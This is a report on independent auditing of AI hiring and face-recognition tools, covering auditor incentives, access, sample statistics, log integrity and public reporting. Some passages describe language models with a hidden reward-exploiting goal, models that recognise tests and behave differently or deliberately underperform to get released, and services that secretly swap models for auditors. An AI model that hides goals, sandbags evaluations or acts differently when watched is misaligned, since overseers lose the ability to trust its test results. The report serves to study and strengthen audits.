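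None of these schemes measures whether assessors find faults. Testing laboratories have long used proficiency tests to check their accuracy. In a test for lead, for example, an organiser sends many laboratories the same sample, whose lead content it knows, and compares their answers. Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories are expected to take part in such tests where they are available and appropriate. No comparable scheme seems to exist for firms that audit hiring tools.

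The closest experiment concerns language models and used researchers, not commercial auditors. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Four teams and one planted fault are too few to estimate how often professional auditors would find such faults, but the exercise shows that assessors can be tested on a model with a known fault.

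An accreditation body could do the same for hiring tools at modest cost. It might prepare ten versions of a CV tool, give five of them a known fault, such as a penalty for career breaks, and ask each audit firm to identify the faulty ones. The faultless versions matter as much as the others, because without them a firm could get a perfect score by objecting to every version. The organiser would need new faults each year, since firms would soon learn to recognise the old ones.

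### Whether to require audits before standards exist

Industry groups argue that lawmakers shouldn't require AI audits before anyone can say what a proper one is. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations made this case in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors. The California Assembly's privacy committee quoted the letter in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex work. They said auditors should have credentials, owe a duty of confidentiality and face consequences for negligence. AB 1405 would have supplied some of what they found missing.

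The chamber also objected to the seven-person commission that SB 813 then put in charge of setting standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. Legislators largely accepted the point. The enacted version has no commission and leaves the work to a state agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. TechNet added that several states, including Ohio and Connecticut, were drafting similar schemes, and that developers could face incompatible ideas of best practice.

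Supporters reply that the profession won't develop until there is demand for it. Firms have little reason to train auditors before they have customers, and standards bodies have little practice to standardise until auditors have done the work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in 2024 that the way to learn what a testing regime should look like was to build a prototype, and by June 2026 it was calling for binding tests of the most advanced models. The history of accountancy partly supports this argument. US securities law required companies to have their accounts audited in the 1930s, and the profession adopted its first general auditing standards only in the late 1940s. But American states had already been licensing accountants for decades when the audit requirement began, so there was a trained workforce, which AI auditing lacks.

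The claim that almost no AI auditors exist also depends on who counts as an auditor. A 2024 study for the British government found 524 firms in the UK that sold some form of AI assurance, of which 84 specialised in it. Many of these sell software or advice, and the study's count doesn't show how many could competently audit a hiring tool. Some supporters of SB 813 also have a stake in the outcome, including Eticas, a company that audits algorithms.

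Until recently, objectors to mandatory independent audits usually won in California. The committee's analysis lists four bills from 2025 that originally required such audits but lost the requirement, including the state's main act on frontier developers. In September 2026, however, SB 1119, on companion chatbots, kept its audit requirement. In the version that the committee described in July, the attorney general was to set professional standards for deciding who was fit to carry out the audits.

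The objectors' letter doesn't address one drawback of waiting, which is that companies go on selling hiring tools in the meantime. But a premature audit can also do harm if an employer stops looking for problems because it has a certificate. Whether to wait depends largely on what the law requires auditors to assess. Lawmakers can require an impact ratio now, since two competent auditors should calculate the same one. But a judgement about whether the CV tool is fair or safe overall will depend on criteria that the auditor chose. For that broader assessment, it would be better to begin with trials in which two firms assess the same system independently, and to make the audit compulsory once their findings mostly agree.

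### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Even a competent assessor may not report what it finds. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required yearly outside audits of heavily polluting plants since the 1990s. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

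- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random sample of the readings at the same plants. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors often underreported pollution. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported values were just under the limit. Across pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant as compliant.

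The new rules made such false passes about 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules during the same period reported more truthfully under the new ones. They evidently knew how to measure smoke, so better training would not have solved the problem. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' emissions vary). The largest cuts came from the plants that polluted most, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

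The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Random assignment might have achieved little without the back-checks, or the back-checks might have been enough by themselves.

Chimney emissions are also easier to check than a hiring tool. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an agreed way of measuring it, so a second engineer could repeat the reading. Someone could check New York's bias audits similarly, by recalculating the ratios from the same records. An opinion that the CV tool's residual risk is acceptable can't be checked this way, and an auditor may tilt it in the client's favour without noticing. The gap between 7% and 59% is a reason to doubt that professional pride will keep AI auditors honest when the client picks them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them, but because of these differences it doesn't estimate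 how often they mislead anyone.

### Changing who pays

California's ban on tying an assessor's pay to the findings would have done little in Gujarat. Plants there could influence auditors without offering a bonus, because an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the next year's work. Stronger reforms change who chooses the assessor, who pays, or both.

| Model | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
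|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market, including SB 813 | Client | Client, whatever the result | A strict assessor may lose the next contract |
| AI Act, systems under the AI Office | Commission | Provider | Applies to few systems, mainly biometric ones |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central fund | Needs many assessors who can replace one another |
| Pooled or public funding | Depends on the design | Industry levy or taxpayers | Whoever controls the fund can influence the assessors |

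Anthropic suggested the last model in its June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee summarises. Governments would fund evaluators or arrange a common pool, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. Evaluators would also be largely free to publish their concerns, including about how the developer treated them during the review. The proposal covers developers of the most advanced models, but a levy on vendors of hiring tools could work the same way. If the vendors' trade association ran the pool, though, assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole, even if they no longer depended on one company.

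Letting clients choose their assessor has advantages. The seller of the CV tool can pick a firm that knows recruitment and that it trusts with its source code, whereas a random draw might assign it a specialist in medical imaging. For face recognition, a draw in 2026 would include only two firms, DEKRA and BSI.

Back-checks are probably the best place to start while assessors are scarce. Clients could still choose and pay their auditors, while a public body would repeat a random sample of audits, say one in 20, and publish how far the results differed. This would take far fewer people than reassigning every audit, and even an auditor eager to keep a client would know that the audit might be repeated. The public body would need access to the same data, so auditors would have to keep it. AB 1405 already requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least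 ten years.

### Questions to put to an assessor

A buyer can't reform the market, but can learn a good deal from an hour's conversation before signing a contract.

- What does your accreditation cover, and who granted it? The certificate should name the type of assessment the buyer needs. If the law requires a notified body, the firm must also be on the Commission's list.
- Will you examine the tool or our procedures? If the answer is "both", the buyer should ask how many days the firm plans to spend on each.
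- Who will do the work? Firms sometimes send a well-known expert to the sales meeting and two recent graduates to the audit. The contract can name the team.
- Have you tried your method on a system with a fault that you knew about? Few firms will have done so. One that has should be able to give the number of faults it found and the number of false alarms.
- What would you conclude from a result near the limit? For the CV tool, a good auditor will ask how many applicants were in each group before saying anything about a ratio of 0.79.
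- When did you last give a client an unfavourable report, and did that client hire you again? The firm can answer without naming anyone. If it has done 50 audits and all were favourable, the buyer should find out why.
- How much of your income comes from us, and what else do you sell us? An audit that costs €20,000 is unlikely to be strict if the same firm hopes for a €500,000 consulting contract.
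- Could another auditor repeat your work? The firm should agree to keep the data, the code and the exact version number of the tool.
- What will you do if we refuse you access to something? The firm should be willing to state the refusal in its report, and to withdraw if it can't reach a conclusion without the missing material.

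## Carrying out the assessment: access, testing and what can be verified

Suppose a large employer won't buy the CV tool without an outside assessment, so the seller hires a firm to do one. The seller wants the firm to confirm that version 3.2 does not unjustifiably disadvantage women. How much of this the firm can check depends on what the seller lets it see, how many applications it can test and whether the tool behaves the same way after the assessment.

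### The engagement, step by step

No law sets out the steps of a voluntary assessment like this one, but a thorough firm would probably take these:

1. Agree on the scope and criteria. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as judging evidence against a stated claim, so the firm and the seller have to write the claim down first. They name the version, the type of job, the length of the shortlist and the impact ratio that counts as a pass. They also list what the firm will not examine, such as manual jobs.
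2. Review the technical file. The assessors look for gaps and contradictions, for example a test report that is older than the version it describes.
3. Interview staff, one at a time. If the file states that the team removed "low-quality" CVs and a developer says they removed the ones that crashed the software, the assessors have found a problem that the file alone would have hidden.
4. Sample records. The firm draws perhaps 60 past rankings at random and follows each from the CV to the score to the recruiter's decision. It has to draw them itself, because a seller that chooses the records can leave out the bad ones.
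5. Repeat the provider's tests. With the same data and the same version, the tool should again shortlist 132 women and 148 men. If it doesn't, something differs from what the file describes.
6. Design new tests. The seller may have adjusted the tool until it passed the old ones. The assessors could write pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, or put the same CV into five layouts.
7. Record the faults. Each entry gives the input, the version, the expected result and the actual one, so that the seller's engineers can reproduce the fault.
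8. Check the corrections. The assessors repeat the failed tests on the new version, and also the ones that the old version passed, in case the correction caused new faults.

A firm short of time will be tempted to stop after the interviews, which take little effort and produce plenty to write about. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what any AI safety test measured and which claims the measurement supports. Interviews and documents mostly support claims about how the seller works. Repeating the seller's test shows whether the file reports it correctly. Only new tests can reveal faults in the tool that the seller never looked for.

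### How far existing audits go

Most published work on auditing whole AI systems proposes a method rather than applying an existing one. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) collected 4,259 documents, mostly from searches in November 2024, and kept the 58 that dealt with how the parts of an AI system work together or with their surroundings. About two thirds of these only conceptualised or proposed an approach. More than half did not specify who the auditor was. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification. The approaches were meant to assess 33 different qualities in total.

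Access was the main constraint. In one case that Davis and colleagues describe, auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because they could not get access to more. Other researchers claimed to audit systems that classify skin cancers but measured only the model's accuracy. Auditors of the CV tool could make the same mistake, since the model may score CVs well even if the software that reads two-column layouts loses half the work history before it reaches the model.

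These percentages don't describe the commercial market. The reviewers searched mainly academic databases, selected papers about how systems fit together, and stopped searching before most current laws existed. Still, a firm looking for a proven procedure to copy would not have found much.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built one at Carnegie Mellon University and tried it out. Their prototype has a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions for each role, a "maturity matrix" and a report template. With the matrix, the assessor rates each stage of a system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the result. The report then gives the whole system one of four grades:

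- The assessor had too little access to evaluate the system.
- The access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
- The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

The lowest grade is a good idea, because it stops a company that refuses access from receiving a report that looks like a pass.

The researchers tested the prototype on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, interviewing four employees, and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven people. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. The interviews revealed problems. A designer of the tagging tool, which the firm never deployed, said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member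 who would use the system could not find out how it later affected people. Three successive teams had worked on the system, so some knowledge of it had been lost.

This early testing shows that structured interviews can reveal organisational faults, but it barely tests the rest of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance results or documentation of either system, so they could not check what people told them. They were also applying their own framework, and a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance, helped to fund the work. One of the experts could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. That objection seems right where assurance is voluntary, unless a customer insists on it, as the large employer does here.

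### What each level of access can show

Assessors often describe access to a system as black-box or white-box. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its intermediate computations. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documents and logs.

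The term "grey-box" has at least two meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for a level of access to the model between black-box and white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the position of a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, prompts and settings but not the model's internals. A contract should therefore list the items that the assessor will receive instead of relying on a label such as "grey-box".

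| Access | What the assessor can find out about the CV tool | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Selection rates for each group, and how a changed name or career break moves the score | Why the score moves, and whether the seller returned the tool's real answer |
| The model's internals | Which parts of a CV influence the score, and signs that someone manipulated the answers | How recruiters use the ranking |
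| Documents, logs and staff | What the seller tested and left out, and what happened to real applicants | Anything that nobody recorded, or that someone altered |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody sees the whole system. Developers have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers notice behaviour that may never occur in a controlled test. The seller of the CV tool can inspect its code, but only the employer knows whether its recruiters read the CVs at the bottom of the list. An assessor needs information from both.

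More access helps with some audit questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained software "auditors" on models with known faults, and varied how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. In one experiment, which used 1,650 small models, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was reasonably large, but access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

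The result was different in a second experiment, with 1,500 small models, in which the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored how well the auditor detected this on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer closest to the output another 0.06, and the layer closest to the input another 0.05.

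These were tiny models with five inputs, and a different detection method might do better, so the figures don't apply to a commercial CV tool, though the pattern probably does. An assessor can calculate an impact ratio from queries alone if it trusts the seller to return genuine scores. Otherwise, it should run the tool on its own computers so that the seller can't swap the answers.

Sellers resist this because a copy of the tool could leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep their test sets private. A seller that obtained the test CVs could train its tool to pass. One technical answer is to test the model in a sealed computing environment that releases only the result. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot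 of cryptographically secure environments for this kind of work at Google DeepMind.

Secrecy also limits what the employer can check afterwards. Buck, a writer at the AI safety group Redwood, distinguishes assessors who report facts that readers must take on trust from assessors who report only their conclusion that things look fine, based on facts they keep private. If the firm publishes the ratio and the number of applicants, the employer has to trust that the figures are honest but can judge whether 0.89 is good enough. An employer told only that the firm saw confidential evidence and was satisfied has to trust the firm's judgement as well as its honesty.

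### What a notified body may demand

An assessor hired under a private contract gets the access the client agrees to. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often receive limited access, information and time. A notified body is in a stronger position, because Annex VII of the AI Act lists what the provider must hand over.

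In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended act, the provider of the stadium's face-recognition system must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several and keeping the kindest answer. Besides examining the technical file and the quality management system, the notified body has these powers:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as its task requires. It may receive this access remotely.
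- It can require more evidence or more tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- It can obtain the trained model, including the relevant parameters, but only as a last resort. It has to give reasons, show that the access is necessary and first exhaust all other reasonable means. The law on trade secrets still applies.
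- It can enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, as part of its later supervision of the quality management system. During periodic audits it may test certified systems again.

If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the refusal is due to the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. For the stadium system, that might mean collecting thousands of new photographs because the old ones included too few people with dark skin.

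Allowing access to the model only as a last resort protects the provider's most valuable secret and, for many questions, hardly hinders the assessor. For example, the notified body can measure how often the system confuses two faces by running it on photographs. But the experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that this order is wrong for detecting manipulated answers, where outputs alone may be worthless. A notified body that suspects cheating would have to exhaust the methods least likely to reveal it before it could request access to the model, which might reveal it. It could avoid much of this problem by running its own tests on a copy of the system that it controls, without inspecting the parameters, but the annex does not specify whether it may insist on a copy at that stage.

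None of these powers apply to the CV tool before sale, because its provider assesses itself.

### How much a sample can settle

Even with full access, an assessor tests a limited number of cases, so chance affects the result. When the provider first tested the CV tool on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the tool shortlisted 120 women and 160 men, a ratio of 0.75. Another 2,000 applications from the same kind of applicants would have given a somewhat different ratio.

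Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval. If assessors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. For a ratio, the usual calculation works on logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary between samples, is:

√((1 − 0.12) / 120 + (1 − 0.16) / 160) = 0.112

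The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.220, on either side, from −0.508 to −0.068. Converting these limits back from logarithms gives ratios of about 0.60 and 0.93.

The whole interval lies below 1, so the sample is good evidence that the tool favours men. But the sample is too small to show whether the true ratio is below 0.8, the provider's limit. If the measured ratio stayed at 0.75, the assessor would need about 11,600 applicants in each group for the interval to exclude 0.8.

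The same doubt applies to the corrected tool's ratio of 0.89, which the risk register listed as acceptable. Its interval runs from about 0.72 to 1.11, so the true ratio could be below the limit of 0.8. A lenient assessor would accept the estimate, while a strict one would ask for the lower end of the interval to be above the limit, which takes about 4,000 applicants in each group at a ratio of 0.89. The firm and the seller should choose between these rules when they agree on the criteria.

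Small vendors may never have 8,000 applications. Testing pairs of CVs that differ only in one detail, such as whether the name is a man's or a woman's, can help because the assessor does not have to separate the effect of that detail from other differences between applicants. But this only tests whether that detail affects the ranking. A tool could ignore names completely and still rank women lower because it penalises career breaks.

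Making too many comparisons can also mislead assessors. If a firm makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that the tool treats equally, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The firm should therefore decide in advance which groups matter most, and repeat any surprising result on new data.

A test that finds no failures can still miss rare ones. Suppose 300 fans who are not banned walk past the stadium's cameras and the system stops none of them. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. An error rate of nearly 1% is therefore still compatible with the test, and in a crowd of 40,000 it would mean about 400 people wrongly stopped at every match.

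Dividing three by the number of error-free tests gives roughly the highest error rate that the tests cannot rule out. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which would still stop about four innocent fans per match, the assessor needs about 30,000 tests without an error. The same rule applies to paperwork. If the firm reads 60 randomly chosen records of the CV tool's rankings and finds nothing wrong, up to about 5% of the records could still contain a fault.

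The approximation assumes that the tests are independent. Ten photographs each of 30 fans are not 300 independent tests, because a system that correctly recognises a person in one photograph will probably recognise them in the others. An assessor's report that gives only the number of photographs may make the evidence look ten times stronger than it is.

### Matching the tested version to the deployed one

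The employer will use whatever version the seller delivers after the assessment, which may not be the one the assessor tested. If the assessor can obtain both copies of the software, it can easily check whether they match by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

This only covers the seller's own software. If the CV tool sends each CV to another company's language model, neither the seller nor the assessor can calculate a hash of that model, so a cheaper one could replace it without notice. Researchers have therefore developed ways to recognise a model from its answers. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that asks questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares the answers from a suspect service with those from the official one. It detected all 155 financially worthwhile substitutions tested across 16 services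 and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

This is impressive, but with only 16 clean controls, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% by the calculation above. The method also needs an official service to compare with, which an assessor may not have if the seller uses a model under a private contract.

Substitution is harder to notice when a dishonest service sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, a case *API-TAIL* (2026) considers. If 5 CVs in 100 go to the cheaper model, the assessor has to find a weak signal among 95 genuine answers. Honest services also differ in how they run the same model, so an assessor who compares answers with only one reference installation may mistake a legitimate technical choice for a swap. *API-TAIL* therefore tests whether any legitimate configuration could have produced the answers.

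A provider can also treat the assessor's queries differently from other users'. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest service could recognise specially constructed queries and send them to the genuine model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that checks based only on output often perform poorly against realistic substitutions, because models from the same family may behave very similarly.

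More simply, the employer can keep 200 CVs from the assessment, mix them with ordinary applications every month and see whether the scores change. This won't identify the model, but the employer mostly cares whether the tool still treats those applicants the same way.

### Logs and who can change them

Logs are the best evidence of how the CV tool ranked real applicants, but the companies under assessment usually keep them. If someone deleted the 200 worst rankings before the firm drew its sample, the sample would look fine. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, it does not require that later changes to the logs be detectable.

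One proposed protocol would grade every audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. It is for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision, and for audits in which the auditor may itself use AI. In the protocol, "substrate" means the technical components a system depends on, such as its model and hosting.

| Grade | Independence of the auditor | Substrate shared with the audited system | Evidence |
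|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reviews its own work | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Second team in the same organisation | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | Outside firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records in a log that an outsider witnesses |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared learned component | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

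The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator's own auditor who relies on the audited company's model and on an agent's account of itself gets a 0. The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the systems involved, maps who pays and instructs whom, compares the technical components, grades each important record and runs their own tests. A named person then gives the opinion, and the report includes all three grades.

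The substrate scale is the most original part. If two AI auditors use the same model, they tend to miss the same faults, so the second adds less than an independent auditor would. For n auditors whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent opinions is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more auditors with the same correlation cannot raise that number above two.

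Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated what their scales imply for an agent that checks invoices. They compared a conventional internal audit, which used a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, to an outside audit, which used different technology and tamper-proof records. In their calculation, the internal audit found and reported 5.9% of the faults the first agent had missed in each of two classes, and none in the other two. The outside audit found and reported at least 77.3% in all four classes.

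These figures come from a model, not from measurements. The researchers chose its inputs, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and they warn against quoting the results as detection rates for real systems. With other plausible inputs, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%, and under a different assumption about the auditors' technology, the 77.3% figure falls to 45.8%. The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that the human auditors find themselves. The zeros are more robust, because nobody can find a fault in a record that someone has rewritten without trace.

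The overall grade can also mislead, so readers should look at all three grades. In the same model, an internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records gets an overall 1 but finds more faults in the worst case than an audit with a 2 on every scale.

The researchers say a system like the CV tool, which scores applications for a person to decide on, needs only a conventional audit, but the evidence scale is still useful for it. At little cost, a seller could send a hash of each day's log to an outside party, which would make later deletions visible. The hashes would not show whether the log was complete when it was sent. If the tool never records CVs that it fails to open, even an unaltered log will omit the applicants the tool treated worst.

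### Tests and real recruiters

An accurate test can still describe a situation that never occurs. *Reality Check* (2025) separates an AI system's immediate outputs, which conventional tests can examine, from the longer-term consequences of using it, which those tests mostly miss. It names employment as one field where this matters. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) similarly object that organisations often judge important systems by fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short trials, and argue for continuing evaluation.

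The CV tool's tests may differ from real use in several ways. The 2,000 test applications come from the past, and the tool may give different scores to CVs that applicants now write with a chatbot. The employer may advertise jobs that the test did not include. Recruiters in a trial know that someone is watching, so they probably read more CVs than they would on a busy day.

The assessor can narrow these differences with a trial at the employer's office. For two months, the tool scores every application, but recruiters don't see the scores. They read all the CVs and decide as usual, and the assessor then compares their choices with the tool's ranking. This tests the tool on real applicants without letting it harm any of them. The trial is slow, however, and can't show how recruiters behave once they see the scores.

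No assessor can establish how well rejected applicants would have done the job, because the employer only sees the performance of the people it hired. An assessor can, however, ask experienced recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked CVs without knowing the scores, and count how many applicants they would have invited to interview. This measures agreement with recruiters, who have their own biases, but it would at least show whether the tool regularly screens out people whom everyone would want to interview.

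### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can tell that someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently, for instance more safely. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, warns that such a model could appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently after release. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that a model may deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities so that its developer releases it without adequate safeguards.

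A model can behave differently in a test than in use without anyone having programmed it to. If the CV tool receives two applications that are identical except for the names "Anna" and "Andreas", they look like a bias test, because real applicants never send such pairs. A language model trained on many descriptions of these tests might score the two equally, but still favour Andreas when the applications arrive separately and are worded differently.

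Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals, to deal with this. The argument is reasonable, although Apollo would itself benefit from such access. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that it will help only in part. They trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models. With 3,000 examples, detectors that saw only the text and word probabilities of the replies scored 0.90 on the 0.5-to-1 scale, and access to one internal layer raised this to 0.98. But detectors with the most data and the deepest access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and an average of only 0.67 on other kinds. An assessor who relied on such a detector could miss a form of deception absent from its training examples.

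For a hiring tool, simpler precautions may work better. The assessor can submit the two CVs in each pair weeks apart, among hundreds of ordinary ones, and vary the wording so that they don't look related. It can also compare the tool's selection rates in the test with those in the employer's logs. If women do well in the test and badly in the logs, the test result doesn't describe the tool in use, though the assessor won't know at once whether the model recognised the test, the applicants changed or the seller delivered another version.

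## Reporting the result, and what two mandatory audit schemes have produced

Once the firm has tested the CV tool, it has to report what it found. The employer's managers want a one-sentence conclusion they can rely on, the seller's engineers want the exact CVs the tool got wrong, and a rejected applicant wants to know how the tool treats people like her. No single document serves all of them, and readers can easily infer more from a document than it contains.

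### Declarations, marks and certificates

The seller of the CV tool carries out its own internal control, then signs a declaration of conformity. The declaration names the tool and the seller and states that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements. If that statement is false, an authority knows whom to hold responsible. But no outsider has checked it, and the declaration contains no test results.

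The CE mark conveys even less. It is the provider's claim to have met every EU law that requires the mark for that product. If a notified body assessed the system, as with the stadium's face recognition, the body's identification number follows the mark. A stand-alone system with a mark but no number has normally had no outside assessment.

A notified body's certificate is stronger evidence, because an outsider has assessed the system. It lasts at most four years for systems listed in Annex III and five for AI in regulated products. The stadium still can't tell from the certificate how often the system confuses two faces, or whether the notified body ran its own tests or accepted the provider's. It would have to ask for the error rates at the distances and light levels at which its cameras operate.

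### Opinions and lists of faults

AI auditors give their opinions with a level of assurance, a practice borrowed from financial auditing. With reasonable assurance, the auditor of the CV tool might write that, in its opinion, version 3.2 met the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, it would write only that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that version 3.2 did not meet them.

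The auditor has done much less work to support the second sentence, even though it sounds like a cautious version of the first. The auditor may have interviewed the developers and looked for oddities in their test report. For reasonable assurance, it would also have drawn its own sample of rankings and repeated the tests. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed probability such as 95%.

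Neither level of assurance makes up for weak criteria. If the criteria leave out age, a favourable opinion is no evidence that the system treats applicants over 55 fairly. Criteria can also cover more than the system's results. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts this kind of audit to New York City's hiring law and adds criteria on how the organisation controls the risk of unequal results and decides which harms to tackle first.

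An auditor who finds serious problems can give a qualified or negative opinion. One who lacks evidence can decline to give a conclusion, which is not a pass.

A list of faults is more useful to the vendor's engineers than any opinion, because they can see from it what to repair. But it is a poor way to compare vendors, because a firm that tests one tool for ten days will probably find more faults than a firm that tests another for two, even if the tools are equally good. An empty list is reassuring only if the report also describes the tests.

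### What should be public

The AI Act will make little of this public for the CV tool. The seller must register the tool in an EU database, with its declaration and instructions for use, but it can keep the test reports in the technical file. A rejected applicant could confirm that the seller claims to comply, but would find the impact ratio only if the seller had included it in the instructions.

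Sellers have some good reasons for secrecy. If a report reveals that the tool rewards the phrase "led a team", applicants will soon use it even when it isn't true. Banned fans could use a list of the camera angles at which the stadium system fails to avoid being recognised. A competitor could also learn from a detailed account of the design. These reasons don't justify withholding the impact ratio or the number of applicants in each group, because those figures reveal almost nothing about how the tool works. A seller that withholds them is probably more worried about embarrassment or a lawsuit.

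It would make sense to publish the criteria, the version, the date, who paid, each group's size and results, and anything the assessor could not examine. Buyers could receive the list of faults and the test conditions in confidence, and authorities could receive everything. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a roughly similar arrangement. Platforms may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from their published reports, but must give the Commission the full text and their reasons for the removals. Illinois will require a public summary of its frontier audits.

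Publishing a report also fails if nobody can use it. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the platforms' reports "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Scott and Jahangir's outlet built a searchable library of the reports that readers can query through an AI assistant.

### The summary that New York requires

New York City has specified what employers must publish in more detail. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an employer to post a summary of the bias audit on the jobs pages of its website before it uses the tool, and to leave it there for at least six months after the last use. For the CV tool, a shortened summary with invented figures might begin like this:

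| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Date of the audit | 3 August 2026 |
| Employer's first use of the tool | 1 September 2026 |
| Data | Test data: 2,000 past applications, ranked afterwards, because no employer had yet used version 3.2 |
| Applicants of unknown sex or ethnicity, left out | 300 |

The results would follow:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
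| Men | 1,000 | 148 | 14.8% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 132 | 13.2% | 0.89 |
| White | 900 | 135 | 15.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 260 | 31 | 11.9% | 0.79 |
| White men | 450 | 72 | 16.0% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 140 | 15 | 10.7% | 0.67 |

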